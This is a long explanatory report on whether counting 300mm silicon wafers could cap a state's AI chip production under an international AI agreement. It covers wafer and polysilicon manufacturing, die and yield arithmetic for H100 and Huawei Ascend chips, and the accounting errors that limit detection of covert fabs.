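# Counting 300mm silicon wafers to limit how many chips a state could be making

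## What counting silicon wafers is meant to show

A silicon wafer is a thin disc of very pure, single-crystal silicon on which manufacturers build computer chips. They make almost all advanced chips, both the logic chips that compute and the memory chips that store data, on wafers 300 millimetres (12 inches) across. Wafer counting is a proposed way to police an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Inspectors would add up the blank 300mm wafers that a state makes or buys and treat the total as a ceiling on its chip production, since it cannot use more wafers than it has. If its known factories account for nearly all of those wafers, few remain for a secret factory.

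As of October 2026, no international agreement limiting AI chips is in force. One full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight schemes for controlling AI internationally, all of which are still proposals.

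### From blank wafer to AI chip

A wafer starts as polysilicon, which is purified silicon made up of many small crystals. A wafer maker melts it, pulls one large crystal from the melt, saws that crystal into slices and polishes them. The slices are now blank wafers, which have no circuits on them.

The blanks then go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers. The wafer plant that makes the blanks is a separate factory, usually owned by a different company. Each wafer that enters the fab's production line counts as one wafer start, and the industry usually gives a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month. Over the following weeks and months, the fab's machines lay down thin films, print patterns on them with light, and etch material away, repeating these steps for each layer. The printing step is called lithography, and for the most advanced chips it requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV)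 machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangular circuits, called dies.

Technicians test the dies, saw the wafer apart and package the dies that pass. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 combines a large processor die with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which are made from separate wafers in another company's fab. Server makers mount the finished packages on boards, which go into data centres.

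Fabs buy several sorts of wafer. A prime wafer is a new wafer good enough to carry chips for sale. Fabs use test wafers to check tools and measure processes, not to make chips for sale. A reclaimed wafer is a used wafer that has been stripped and repolished for reuse. A polished wafer has a bare silicon surface, while an epitaxial wafer has an added layer of very pure crystal on top. Qualification is the testing a chipmaker does to approve one supplier's wafer for one production process.

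Leaving out wafers that carry chips is a worse error than including test wafers. An undercount can put the estimated limit below the number of chips the state is making, while an overcount only makes the limit higher than it needs to be.

### Why a limit on AI chips leads back to the fab

An agreement on AI chips has to specify how much computing power a party may keep outside supervision. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets this limit very low, requiring any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, they would take about a week to complete a training run of 10^22 arithmetic operations, the level at which monitoring begins, and two years to complete one of 10^24, the level at which the ban begins.

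Clusters that small are hard to find once the chips have left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more, but at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 megawatts, and that a state could hide several such clusters and link them for one training run. They would rather track chips from the fabs, fewer than 20 of which make cutting-edge AI chips, than search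 for secret data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme depends heavily on knowing where the fabs are. Inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, provided that every new chip goes straight to a monitored facility. An undeclared fab breaks that condition. Its chips appear in no registry, so inspectors have to keep searching for hidden data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten hold that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to last for the coming years. Scher and Thiergart also think a chip supply chain would be very difficult to build covertly. If they are right, a wafer count guards against a threat that hardly exists yet.

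Their judgement is about secret construction, though, and a state has easier options. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists three ways to produce AI chips in secret: under-report the output of a declared fab, install undeclared machines in a declared fab, or run an undeclared fab. All three need wafers, although only the last needs a secret building.

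### Why wafers and not something else

Every die takes up some area on a wafer, so the number of wafers limits the number of chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could also bound a fab's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Those figures measure what a fab could make, and inspectors can collect them only at fabs they can enter. A lithography machine that inspectors miss can also print chips for years. But a fab uses up its wafers, so a secret fab would need new ones every month (or a very large stockpile), and each delivery is another chance for someone to notice that the records do not match.

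Wafers are also separate solid objects that inspectors can count, box and mark. Process gases and chemicals are measured by volume, and the amount needed per chip varies with the recipe. A handful of companies have made nearly all 300mm wafers for decades, so inspectors might be able to account for most wafers using a few sets of sales records. That advantage shrinks where a state makes its own wafers, as China increasingly does.

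Scher and Thiergart, however, raise the concern that raw materials in general may not be specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. This is a serious concern for wafers, because phone processors and ordinary memory chips are also made from 300mm wafers. A wafer count therefore caps the total number of advanced chips a state can make but gives little indication of how many are for AI. In a country with a large chip industry, a small diversion could fall within the count's normal margin of error. The count is also far too coarse for the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s, because a single wafer has room for several dozen dies of that size. At best, it would catch bulk production, where suppliers had delivered many thousands of wafers that no declared fab had started processing.

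Nuclear inspection is the nearest precedent for this kind of bookkeeping, and its record is mixed. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that do not have nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the accounts on site. Baker finds no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. But inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite the inspections. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and its routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of these cases. It acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and it had special powers from the UN Security Council in Iraq after the Gulf War.

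Most of these cases involved states where the Additional Protocol, the stronger inspection rules of the 1990s, was not in force, so they are weak evidence about what fuller accounting could achieve. Newer rules reach further up the supply chain. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to uranium mines and mills, and the 2015 agreement with Iran added continuous monitoring of them and a procurement channel that required UN approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. A wafer count would also track material early in the supply chain, and it would have the same weakness of missing material produced outside the accounts.

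### What the published proposals would monitor

Several proposals discuss chip production in some detail. None describes counting blank wafers to check how many chips a state is making, though a few come close.

Scher and Thiergart offer the longest list of tools. Key companies in the supply chain would register their plants with a central verifier. Firms would keep chain-of-custody records of each transfer and period of storage for components. Inspectors would visit fabs, watch them by camera, interview employees and audit inventories, to confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. Scher and Thiergart think that fab inspection is highly feasible and could start within a year. They rate the tracking of raw materials and component parts lower, at medium feasibility and one to three years, and leave the details to later work. An inventory audit would presumably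 include the fab's stock of blank wafers. But audits only cover fabs that let inspectors in, and fabs that the inspectors don't know about are the harder problem.

Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods, including fab inspections and the analysis of customs data. Customs officers would look for unexplained movements of hardware, equipment or raw materials, such as a surge in imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need. Wasil and colleagues list local chip manufacture as a way to evade customs analysis. Customs data would also miss wafers made in a domestic plant, since they never cross a border.

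The reasoning closest to a wafer count is in an appendix to Baker's study. To catch a declared fab that under-reports its output, he would monitor what the fab buys and look for undeclared purchases of "chip manufacturing materials". To catch an undeclared fab, he would monitor what the suppliers sell. Together, the two checks would compare deliveries with declared use, as a wafer count would. However, Baker does not single out wafers or suggest using the materials to calculate an upper limit on chip output. He also combines these checks with others, such as instruments on the chip-making machines and continuous monitoring at the fab's gates, and he presents the whole scheme as an illustration of how nuclear methods could carry over, not as a policy he recommends.

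Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of "AI chip production facilities and key inputs to chip production", so that every new AI chip is monitored until it reaches a declared facility and no unmonitored supply chain can form. Where monitoring is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would need the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council. Blank wafers could well fall under "key inputs", but the draft leaves the monitoring methods and most definitions to an unwritten annex. Monitoring of chip production would start with fabrication, and the article lists memory, logic, testing, packaging and assembly, all of which come after the making of blank wafers.

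*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists silicon wafers as an example of a material to which governments might restrict access, and EUV machines as an example of equipment. Restricting wafers doesn't require counting them, since a government can refuse to sell wafers to a country without knowing how many that country already has. Wafers can also be counted without restricting trade.

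Koopmanschap and Barten's table comparing policies for new chips has rows for fab inspections, production caps, production tracking and export controls on fab equipment, but none for wafers or other materials. This omission would be weak evidence on its own, because the table merges related policies and has no separate row for Scher and Thiergart's entry on raw materials. But it is consistent with what the individual proposals contain.

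A likely reason for the neglect is that the supply chain has narrower points closer to the finished AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates advanced packaging, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes EUV machines. As long as a state depends on those firms, inspectors can learn more from them than from a wafer maker whose product might end up in a phone. Wafers matter more once a state can make AI chips without those firms, but by then it may well be making its own wafers too.

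## How many wafers a given number of AI chips needs

Even for a state that makes its own wafers, inspectors could write the ceiling for a given year as a sum:

wafer starts ≤ domestic production + imports − exports + opening stock + reclaimed wafers returned to production

Domestic production covers every 300mm blank that the country's wafer plants finish during the year, whoever owns the plants. Imports and exports cover blanks that cross the border. Opening stock is every blank already in the country on the first day of the year, including those in wafer makers' and distributors' warehouses. The inventory audits that Scher and Thiergart propose would provide this figure for declared fabs but not for undeclared warehouses. Reclaimed wafers need their own term because a blank that is reclaimed can account for two wafer starts.

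The sum does not subtract the wafers left in stock at the end of the year. Subtracting them would reduce the limit, but a state that had secretly used some wafers could claim that they were still in storage, or falsify records to show that they had been exported. To keep the limit valid, inspectors should use the highest plausible figure for everything they add and the lowest plausible figure for everything they subtract.

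Wafers that a foreign fab has already printed with circuits need to be counted separately, since they add to a state's supply of chips without using any of its blank wafers. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. Even a perfect count of China's blank wafers would not have included these dies.

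### Overcounts and undercounts

Suppose a state's records add up to 1,000,000 wafers for the year, and its declared fabs started 900,000. At most 100,000 remain for a secret fab. If inspectors can confirm that the declared fabs used 80,000 of the remaining wafers as test wafers, which never carry chips, the figure drops to 20,000. Inspectors can also subtract wafers they confirm broke before use.

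If a hidden wafer plant made another 50,000 blank wafers and they were used to make chips, the inspectors' total would be 50,000 too low. The secret fab could have processed 70,000 wafers, while the inspectors would believe it had 20,000 at most.

The two errors can offset each other. If the inspectors had not subtracted the test wafers, their limit of 100,000 would still have been true, though only by luck. Removing an overcount makes the limit more informative, but it also removes slack that could have covered wafers the inspectors missed. Inspectors therefore have more reason to look for hidden sources of wafers once they start making deductions.

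### From a wafer to working dies

A 300mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², and the processor die of Nvidia's H100 measures about 814 mm². Dividing one by the other, as the University of North Dakota's *Chip Manufacturing Process (Cont.)* does in its simplest equation, gives 86 dies. That is too many, because rectangles do not fill a circle. The usual correction, which the online explainer *Die Per Wafer Formula* traces to a textbook by Rabaey, subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge:

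dies per wafer = π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The second term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which is roughly the number of dies the edge cuts through. For the H100, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies.

The exact number of dies that fit on a wafer depends on the shape of the die and on how the fab lays out the grid. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, tested several formulas for estimating this number against exact counts and gives coefficients that make them accurate enough to use. AnySilicon, a chip-industry website with its own calculator, still advises designers to get the final figure from the foundry, the company making their chips. The difference doesn't matter much for a treaty, because an error of three dies in 63 changes the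 wafer count by about 5%, far less than the uncertainty about how many of those dies work.

If the yield, the share of dies that work, is 60 to 80%, a wafer gives 38 to 50 good H100 dies, so a million of them take about 20,000 to 26,000 wafers. This yield range is an assumption about a competent foundry, since foundries rarely publish yields for individual products.

Yield falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates in its analysis of Huawei's chip production that if a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm² yields 70%, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. That calculation assumes that yield falls exponentially with area. The North Dakota course uses a different equation, 1 / (1 + defects per area × die area)^n, where n depends on the number of critical manufacturing steps. With n set to 2 and the same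 phone processor as the starting point, this equation gives 22% for the large die, nearly double Epoch AI's figure.

Inspectors who turn a wafer limit into a chip limit should assume that every die works. If they assume a yield of 30% and the fab achieves 50%, the state can make more chips than the supposed maximum without hiding any wafers. Some failed dies may also be usable. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* points out that when a die fails because it misses its speed or voltage target, the maker may still sell it as a weaker product. At 100% yield, a million H100-size dies need only about 16,000 wafers.

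### Chips with two processor dies

Newer accelerators, as the industry calls AI processors, often join two dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two, each close to the limit of about 850 mm² that Epoch AI gives for a single die. A wafer has room for about 60 of these, enough for at most 30 accelerators. (The memory stacks and the silicon base that connects everything come from other wafers.)

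Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, because it now depends more on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and less on dies from TSMC.

Yield estimates for AI chips made at SMIC range from about 20% to 40%, and most are second-hand. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* repeats a 20% figure from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) cites a Mizuho Securities analyst who estimated the 910C's yield at around 30%. TrendForce cites a *Financial Times* report of nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. For Cambricon, a Huawei rival that also uses SMIC, Tom's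 Hardware reports that about one die in five meets its targets.

The CSIS figures provide a check on the formula. CSIS calculates that 50,000 wafers a month at 20% yield would make 400,000 910Cs. That works out at 80 candidate dies per wafer, which is also what the formula gives.

| Accelerator | Processor dies | Candidate dies per wafer | Assumed yield | Wafers per million accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
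| Nvidia H100 | one of 814 mm² | 63 | 60–80% | 20,000–26,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | two of about 850 mm² | 60 | 60–80% | 42,000–56,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | two of about 665 mm² | 80 | 20–40% | 63,000–125,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | two of about 400 mm² | 143 | 20–40% | 35,000–70,000 |

The row for the Ascend 950 is the least certain, because the yield estimates come from other chips. The 950's dies are smaller, so a larger share should work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone example, about 35% of them would work, compared with 18% of the 910C's. At those rates, a wafer would give 50 good dies for the 950 and 14 for the 910C. The table also leaves out packages that fail in assembly. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages succeed, which would raise the wafer counts in both Huawei rows by a quarter.

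An agreement that limits computing power also requires converting between computing power and the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Ascend 950 does roughly half as much arithmetic as an H100, so matching a million H100s takes about two million Ascend 950s, or 70,000 to 140,000 wafers. Nvidia's 2026 chips are each equivalent to nearly four H100s on average. If they all had two dies of Blackwell's size, the same computing power would take only 11,000 to 14,000 wafers. The same number of wafers can thus yield very different amounts of computing power, depending on who designs and makes the chips. This helps inspectors when a state has poor technology, because the state has to divert more wafers to get the same computing power.

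### How many wafers Huawei uses

Estimates of Huawei's output of Ascend chips in 2025 range from 700,000 (Mizuho) to 805,000 (Patel and colleagues), with Epoch AI at 800,000. For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million, made up of about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs.

At yields of 20 to 40%, the 950s would take 37,000 to 75,000 wafers. The 910Cs would take another 27,000 to 54,000 if SMIC made all their dies, but some of the dies come from the stock that Huawei obtained from TSMC. Huawei's AI processors for the year therefore account for 37,000 to 129,000 Chinese wafers, or about 3,000 to 11,000 a month.

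Patel and colleagues write that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". This can't be right for dies of the 910C's size, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies, of which 320,000 to 640,000 would work. A year of production at that rate would give about four to eight million working dies, so Patel and colleagues may have meant a yearly figure.

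The stock from TSMC is also hard to estimate. The 2.9 million dies would have filled about 36,000 wafers even if every die had worked. A year earlier, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, described "thousands" of wafers obtained from TSMC through other firms, and called this a low volume compared with the tens of thousands that SMIC had processed for Huawei. Well-informed outsiders can evidently be off by a factor of several on a quantity that would matter to a treaty.

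High-bandwidth memory probably limits Huawei's output of AI chips. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both identify it as a tighter constraint than SMIC's supply of wafers. A ceiling calculated from processor wafers would therefore be well above the number of complete AI chips that Huawei can make at present.

### The same wafers as a share of China's total

SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, expects China to have more than 70 working 300mm fabs in 2026, with a combined capacity of 3.21 million wafers a month, about a third of the world's total. The Chinese wafer maker National Silicon Industry Group (NSIG) quotes this forecast in a July 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, *上海硅产业集团股份有限公司关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告*. That capacity is about 38.5 million wafers a year.

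A million H100-size dies would take 0.05 to 0.07% of that, and all of Huawei's AI processors for 2026 would take 0.1 to 0.3%. Leaving out foreign-owned fabs, whose parent companies might open their records to inspectors, hardly raises these percentages, because Chinese-owned fabs account for about 2.5 million wafers a month.

The national total is useless as a direct ceiling on AI chips, because its 38.5 million wafers have room for about 2.4 billion H100-size dies, more than a hundred times the number of frontier AI chips in the world. Only the wafers left over after subtracting declared use could be evidence of a secret fab.

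Errors in the accounts are likely to be much larger than the number of wafers diverted. One source of error is the difference between capacity and wafer starts. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but only 68.1% in the first quarter of 2023. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, reported 102.8%, so even a fab's stated capacity is not a hard maximum. If inspectors misjudged the national utilization rate by one percentage point, their count would be off by 385,000 wafers a year, enough for 15 to 19 million H100-size dies.

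Better access would remove some of this uncertainty, since inspectors could read wafer starts from a declared fab's production records instead of estimating them. Uncertainty about stocks would remain. At full capacity, China's fabs would use about 106,000 wafers a day, so an error of one day's stock would be enough wafers for four to five million H100-size dies. Stocks can change by weeks of supply. NSIG describes customers for smaller wafers cutting their safety stocks from more than 90 days to between 45 and 60 days when demand fell. If 300mm fabs cut theirs from 90 days to 60, they would use more than three million wafers beyond the year's purchases.

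### How accurate the count has to be

No published proposal specifies how many missing wafers should count as a violation. Scher and Thiergart worry about a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s, which would take only 100 to 130 wafers, too few for any national wafer count to reveal. A million chips is closer to the scale at which counting might help, but the result would still depend heavily on which wafers inspectors have to account for.

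| Violation in one year | Wafers to account for | Share of them diverted |
|---|---|---|
| One million H100-size dies | all of China's 300mm capacity, 38.5 million | 0.05–0.07% |
| Ten million H100-size dies | all of China's 300mm capacity, 38.5 million | 0.5–0.7% |
| One million H100-size dies | one fab of average Chinese size, 550,000 | 4–5% |
| One million Ascend 950s | China's leading-edge capacity, 240,000–540,000 | 6–29% |

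The combined error in the accounts has to be smaller than the share in the last column, preferably several times smaller, or an honest state will repeatedly trigger false alarms. A violation ten times as large allows ten times the error, but accounting for 38.5 million wafers to within half a percent would still be very demanding. Spreading a violation over several years makes it harder to detect. A state that made its million dies over five years would need only 4,000 to 5,000 wafers a year.

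A country with one declared fab is a much easier case. If the fab and its suppliers kept ordinary business records, their wafer counts might agree to within 4%, and inspectors could visit every place where the unaccounted-for wafers might be. In a country with no declared fab, almost any large delivery of blank 300mm wafers would need an explanation.

For China, the most promising option is to count only the wafers that go to leading-edge production lines, which can make AI processors. A million Ascend 950s would then use a noticeable share of the wafers counted. Ten million would need 350,000 to 700,000 wafers, which is comparable to those lines' total capacity, so a state that kept up its declared production would need hidden fabs about as large as the declared ones.

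But nobody outside China seems to know how large the declared ones are. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for chips of the 7-nanometre class and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they consider conservative. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reported in February 2026 that the whole country made fewer than 20,000 a month and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites an estimate by the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 for a wider group that includes older 22- and 28-nanometre processes. That estimate fits better with Nikkei's lower number. Hua Hong may add several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

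Some of the disagreement may come from comparing capacity with output. SMIC's co-chief executive has said that the company bought some key machines before it could get the supporting equipment, so the machines may not form working lines this year. The difference between 20,000 and 45,000 wafers a month is 300,000 a year, or enough processor dies for four to nine million Ascend 950s.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, combined commercial data on individual fabs from SEMI and the research firm TechInsights and found that the two sources often disagree about which processes a fab runs. SEMI lists only one feature size per fab, often the smallest, so an analyst can easily overestimate a fab's advanced capacity. The OECD also warns that Chinese companies have little incentive to disclose what they can make, and that data providers have sometimes updated their data only after the press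 reported on new fabs. It concludes that China's total capacity is probably higher than the OECD estimate.

Inspectors would also need to know that wafers delivered for older chips are not used for advanced ones. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC fabs connected by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The United States restricts sales to one as an advanced fab, while the other can import equipment as a producer of older chips. Inspectors who counted only deliveries to the advanced fab would miss any wafers that arrived over the track. They would have to count wafers as they enter the advanced production line, or treat the two buildings as one fab and include the wafers for older chips in the total.

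## How 300mm wafers are made, and how hard a hidden wafer plant would be

A wafer count also fails if a state makes blank wafers in a plant that inspectors don't know about. How hard such a plant would be to hide depends on how large it would have to be and on what its owners would have to buy from companies that inspectors can question.

### From quartz to polysilicon

The raw material is quartz, which is silicon dioxide. Smelters heat it with carbon in an electric furnace, and the carbon removes the oxygen. The remaining silicon metal is about 98 to 99.5% pure, according to *China Plans to Dominate a Key Semiconductor Material* (2025), published by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF.

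That is far too impure for chips. The most widely used way to purify it is the Siemens process, according to ICIS, a firm that tracks commodity markets. Polysilicon makers react the silicon with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at about 32°C, and distil it repeatedly to remove impurities. They then feed the vapour, mixed with hydrogen, into a reactor containing thin silicon rods heated to about 1,100°C. Silicon from the gas settles on the rods, which thicken over several days. Workers then break the rods into chunks and clean them, and careless handling at this stage can contaminate the silicon again.

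The industry states silicon purity in "nines", so 9N means 99.9999999% pure. Solar cells need about 6N to 9N and chips 9N to 11N, according to a 2023 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange by the wafer maker 中欣晶圆 (Hangzhou Semiconductor Wafer). ITIF and the German polysilicon maker Wacker both give 12N for chips. The German market-research firm Bernreuter Research disputes this in *A silicon purity of 12N only exists in the world of marketers*. Wacker's own measurements show at least 9 dopant atoms per trillion, or 5 after subtracting the dopants that cancel each other out, while 12N allows only 1. Bernreuter considers 11N realistic.

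Dopants are elements such as boron and phosphorus that change how silicon conducts electricity. The nines cover only dopants, not carbon, oxygen, hydrogen or metals, as Bernreuter points out. This matters for judging whether a secret plant could use solar-grade silicon. Wafer makers deliberately add boron to a common type of lightly doped wafer, at roughly 25 atoms per billion. Silicon at 9N would bring in about one unwanted dopant atom per billion, a small error that the wafer maker could largely correct for. The carbon and metals that the grade leaves out are a bigger worry. PV Tech's *Silicon for solar applications* explains that solar manufacturers also have to keep some metals below critical levels, but avoid paying for more purity than a solar cell needs.

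### Growing the crystal

Wafer makers turn polysilicon into a single crystal by the Czochralski method. They load a few hundred kilograms of chunks into a quartz crucible inside a furnace called a puller, and melt them at just over 1,400°C under argon gas. They dip a small seed crystal into the melt and draw it slowly upwards while it rotates. Silicon freezes onto the seed and continues its atomic pattern. The operators first grow a thin neck to get rid of flaws in the seed, then widen the crystal to slightly more than 300 mm and keep it at that diameter for a metre or more of its length.

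Freezing also purifies the silicon, but it removes some impurities much better than others. The concentration of iron in the crystal is only about a hundred-thousandth of that in the melt, while the concentration of boron is about 80% of that in the melt. A grower can therefore tolerate some iron in the polysilicon, though impurities build up in the melt as the crystal grows.

A run can fail if a particle or a temperature swing disturbs the growing surface. The crystal then loses its regular structure, and the operators have to remelt or scrap the damaged part. Other defects show up only in special tests, and controlling them takes most of the skill.

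Oxygen enters the melt as the hot silicon slowly dissolves the quartz crucible. A moderate amount strengthens the wafer and forms small clusters in its interior that trap stray metals. Too much is a problem because clusters also form near the surface, where the transistors are built. Growers control the oxygen by adjusting the crucible's rotation and the flow of argon, and many pullers for 300mm crystals also have magnets that slow the melt's movement.

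Whether voids form depends on how fast the crystal rises, v, and how steeply its temperature falls just above the melt, G. If v/G is above a critical value, the crystal freezes with too many empty sites in its lattice, and as it cools these gather into voids about a tenth of a micrometre across. If v/G is below that value, surplus atoms get stuck between the lattice sites and form loops, which do more damage to chips. To avoid both defects, the grower has to keep v/G within a narrow band across the crystal's full width and along its whole length. This is difficult because the edge cools faster than the centre, and it requires carefully designed heaters and insulation, many trial crystals and slow pulling.

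A secret plant could pull its crystals quickly, accept the voids, and cover them with an epitaxial layer, which has hardly any. It would then need epitaxial reactors, but less of the crystal-growing experience that established firms have built up over decades.

Pullers are no longer a reliable chokepoint for China. From 2020 to 2022, 中欣晶圆 bought all its pullers from Shanghai Hanhong and a related seller. Hanhong and 中欣晶圆 both belong to the network of companies around Ferrotec, a Japanese industrial group. 中欣晶圆 describes Hanhong as one of the few Chinese firms able to make large semiconductor pullers, and says it could buy from foreign makers instead, but that switching would hurt quality for some time. China's solar industry also has long experience with crystals roughly 300 mm across, from which manufacturers cut the largest solar wafers, squares 210 mm on a side. Solar crystals can have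 many more defects than semiconductor crystals, so a solar puller isn't a ready substitute, but a few semiconductor pullers would not stand out in a solar plant.

Crucibles wear out quickly and need very pure quartz. ITIF says the supply of high-purity quartz is heavily concentrated in one mine at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. 中欣晶圆 gets its crucibles from Dunyuan Juxin, another Chinese company in the Ferrotec network, and from Momentive in the United States and Shin-Etsu in Japan. Dunyuan had no large-scale sales of 32-inch crucibles in 2020 but was selling them to outside customers by 2021.

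### From crystal to finished wafer

The wafer maker grinds the crystal to an exact diameter, cuts a small notch to mark its orientation and slices it with a wire saw. Sawing leaves a damaged, uneven surface. Grinding flattens the slices, etching removes the damaged silicon, and polishing with a chemical slurry produces a mirror finish. The maker then cleans the slices and inspects them with lasers that detect particles and pits. A slice can crack, warp, come out too uneven for lithography or pick up metal from a polishing pad.

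Some wafers then go into an epitaxial reactor, which heats them to over 1,000°C in hydrogen and a silicon-bearing gas to grow a few micrometres of new crystal on the surface. A plant can skip this step, as the 300mm line of 中欣晶圆 does for most of its wafers. The original plan for that line was 2.4 million wafers a year, including 600,000 epitaxial ones.

Most of the finishing machines that 中欣晶圆 lists come from Japanese suppliers. It bought grinders from Okamoto and Lapmaster Wolters Japan, polishers from Okamoto and Mabuchi, and cleaning machines from Shibaura. The American company KLA is a leading supplier of inspection machines, and Applied Materials and the Dutch company ASM sell epitaxial reactors. None of these firms has a monopoly like ASML's in EUV lithography. 中欣晶圆 reports that machines for 300mm wafers are not interchangeable with those for smaller sizes at any of the main stages,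 so a state secretly converting an old 200mm plant would have to buy a new set.

### How much silicon a wafer takes

A finished 300mm wafer is 775 micrometres thick and weighs about 128 grams. A million wafers a month would therefore add up to about 1,500 tonnes of silicon a year, but the wafer maker has to start with much more.

中欣晶圆 reports that in 2022 crystal growth turned 67.2% of its polysilicon into usable crystal, slicing produced 99.6% of the expected number of wafers, 98.8% of those passed grinding, and 94.2% of those then passed polishing, for a combined yield of 62%. The slicing figure can't include the silicon that the saw turns to dust, because it compares the actual number of wafers with an estimate based on the crystal's weight, and it exceeded 100% in both 2020 and 2021. Assuming each wafer uses up 1.1 mm of crystal, including what is lost in sawing, grinding and polishing,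 it needs about 290 grams of polysilicon at that yield.

The company's purchases provide a separate check. Dividing what it spent on polysilicon by the average price it paid gives about 2,400 tonnes for 2020 to 2022. The industry reports wafer output by area, and the company made 857 million square inches over the same period. One 300mm wafer is about 110 square inches, so this works out at 310 grams of polysilicon per 300mm wafer. Single-year figures range from about 275 to 375 grams, partly because polysilicon is not always used in the year it is bought. The company also makes smaller, thinner wafers, so the two methods agree this closely partly by luck, but 300 grams is a reasonable working figure.

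A million wafers a month would then take about 3,600 tonnes of polysilicon a year. The broker's report *突围“硅屏障”* (唐, 2025) puts world wafer shipments in 2024 at 12,266 million square inches. At the same rate of use, all the world's chip wafers would need about 35,000 tonnes, which fits ITIF's statement that solar accounts for at least 95% of the polysilicon market.

ITIF puts China's polysilicon capacity in 2024 at 3.25 million tonnes, with 56% in use, so China made about 1.8 million tonnes, nearly all of it for solar cells. Bernreuter Research's *Top Ten Polysilicon Makers Nearly All Chinese* (2025) puts China's share of world output that year at 93.5%.

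A secret fab would need very little polysilicon. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, roughly China's entire leading-edge output by Nikkei Asia's estimate, would use 240,000 wafers a year, not counting test wafers. Making those wafers would take 72 tonnes of polysilicon, which China's polysilicon industry produces in about twenty minutes. Tracking polysilicon could therefore help only if silicon pure enough for chips were hard to get.

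### Who makes semiconductor-grade polysilicon

Polysilicon pure enough for chips was hard to get for a long time. 中欣晶圆 names the main producers as Wacker in Germany, Tokuyama and Mitsubishi Materials in Japan, Hemlock in the United States and OCI in South Korea. Wacker, the largest, claims that nearly half of all microchips are made with its polysilicon, which would mean about 17,000 tonnes a year. That is plausible, since its two German plants exported around 27,000 tonnes of solar and chip grades combined in 2025, according to Bernreuter Research's *US trade case to make or break Wacker’s solar polysilicon unit*.

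In 2020, 中欣晶圆 imported all its semiconductor-grade polysilicon. By 2022 the imported share had fallen to 86%, because the company had started buying from a Chinese producer, Jiangsu Xinhua. It still relied mainly on Wacker for the polysilicon in its 300mm crystals.

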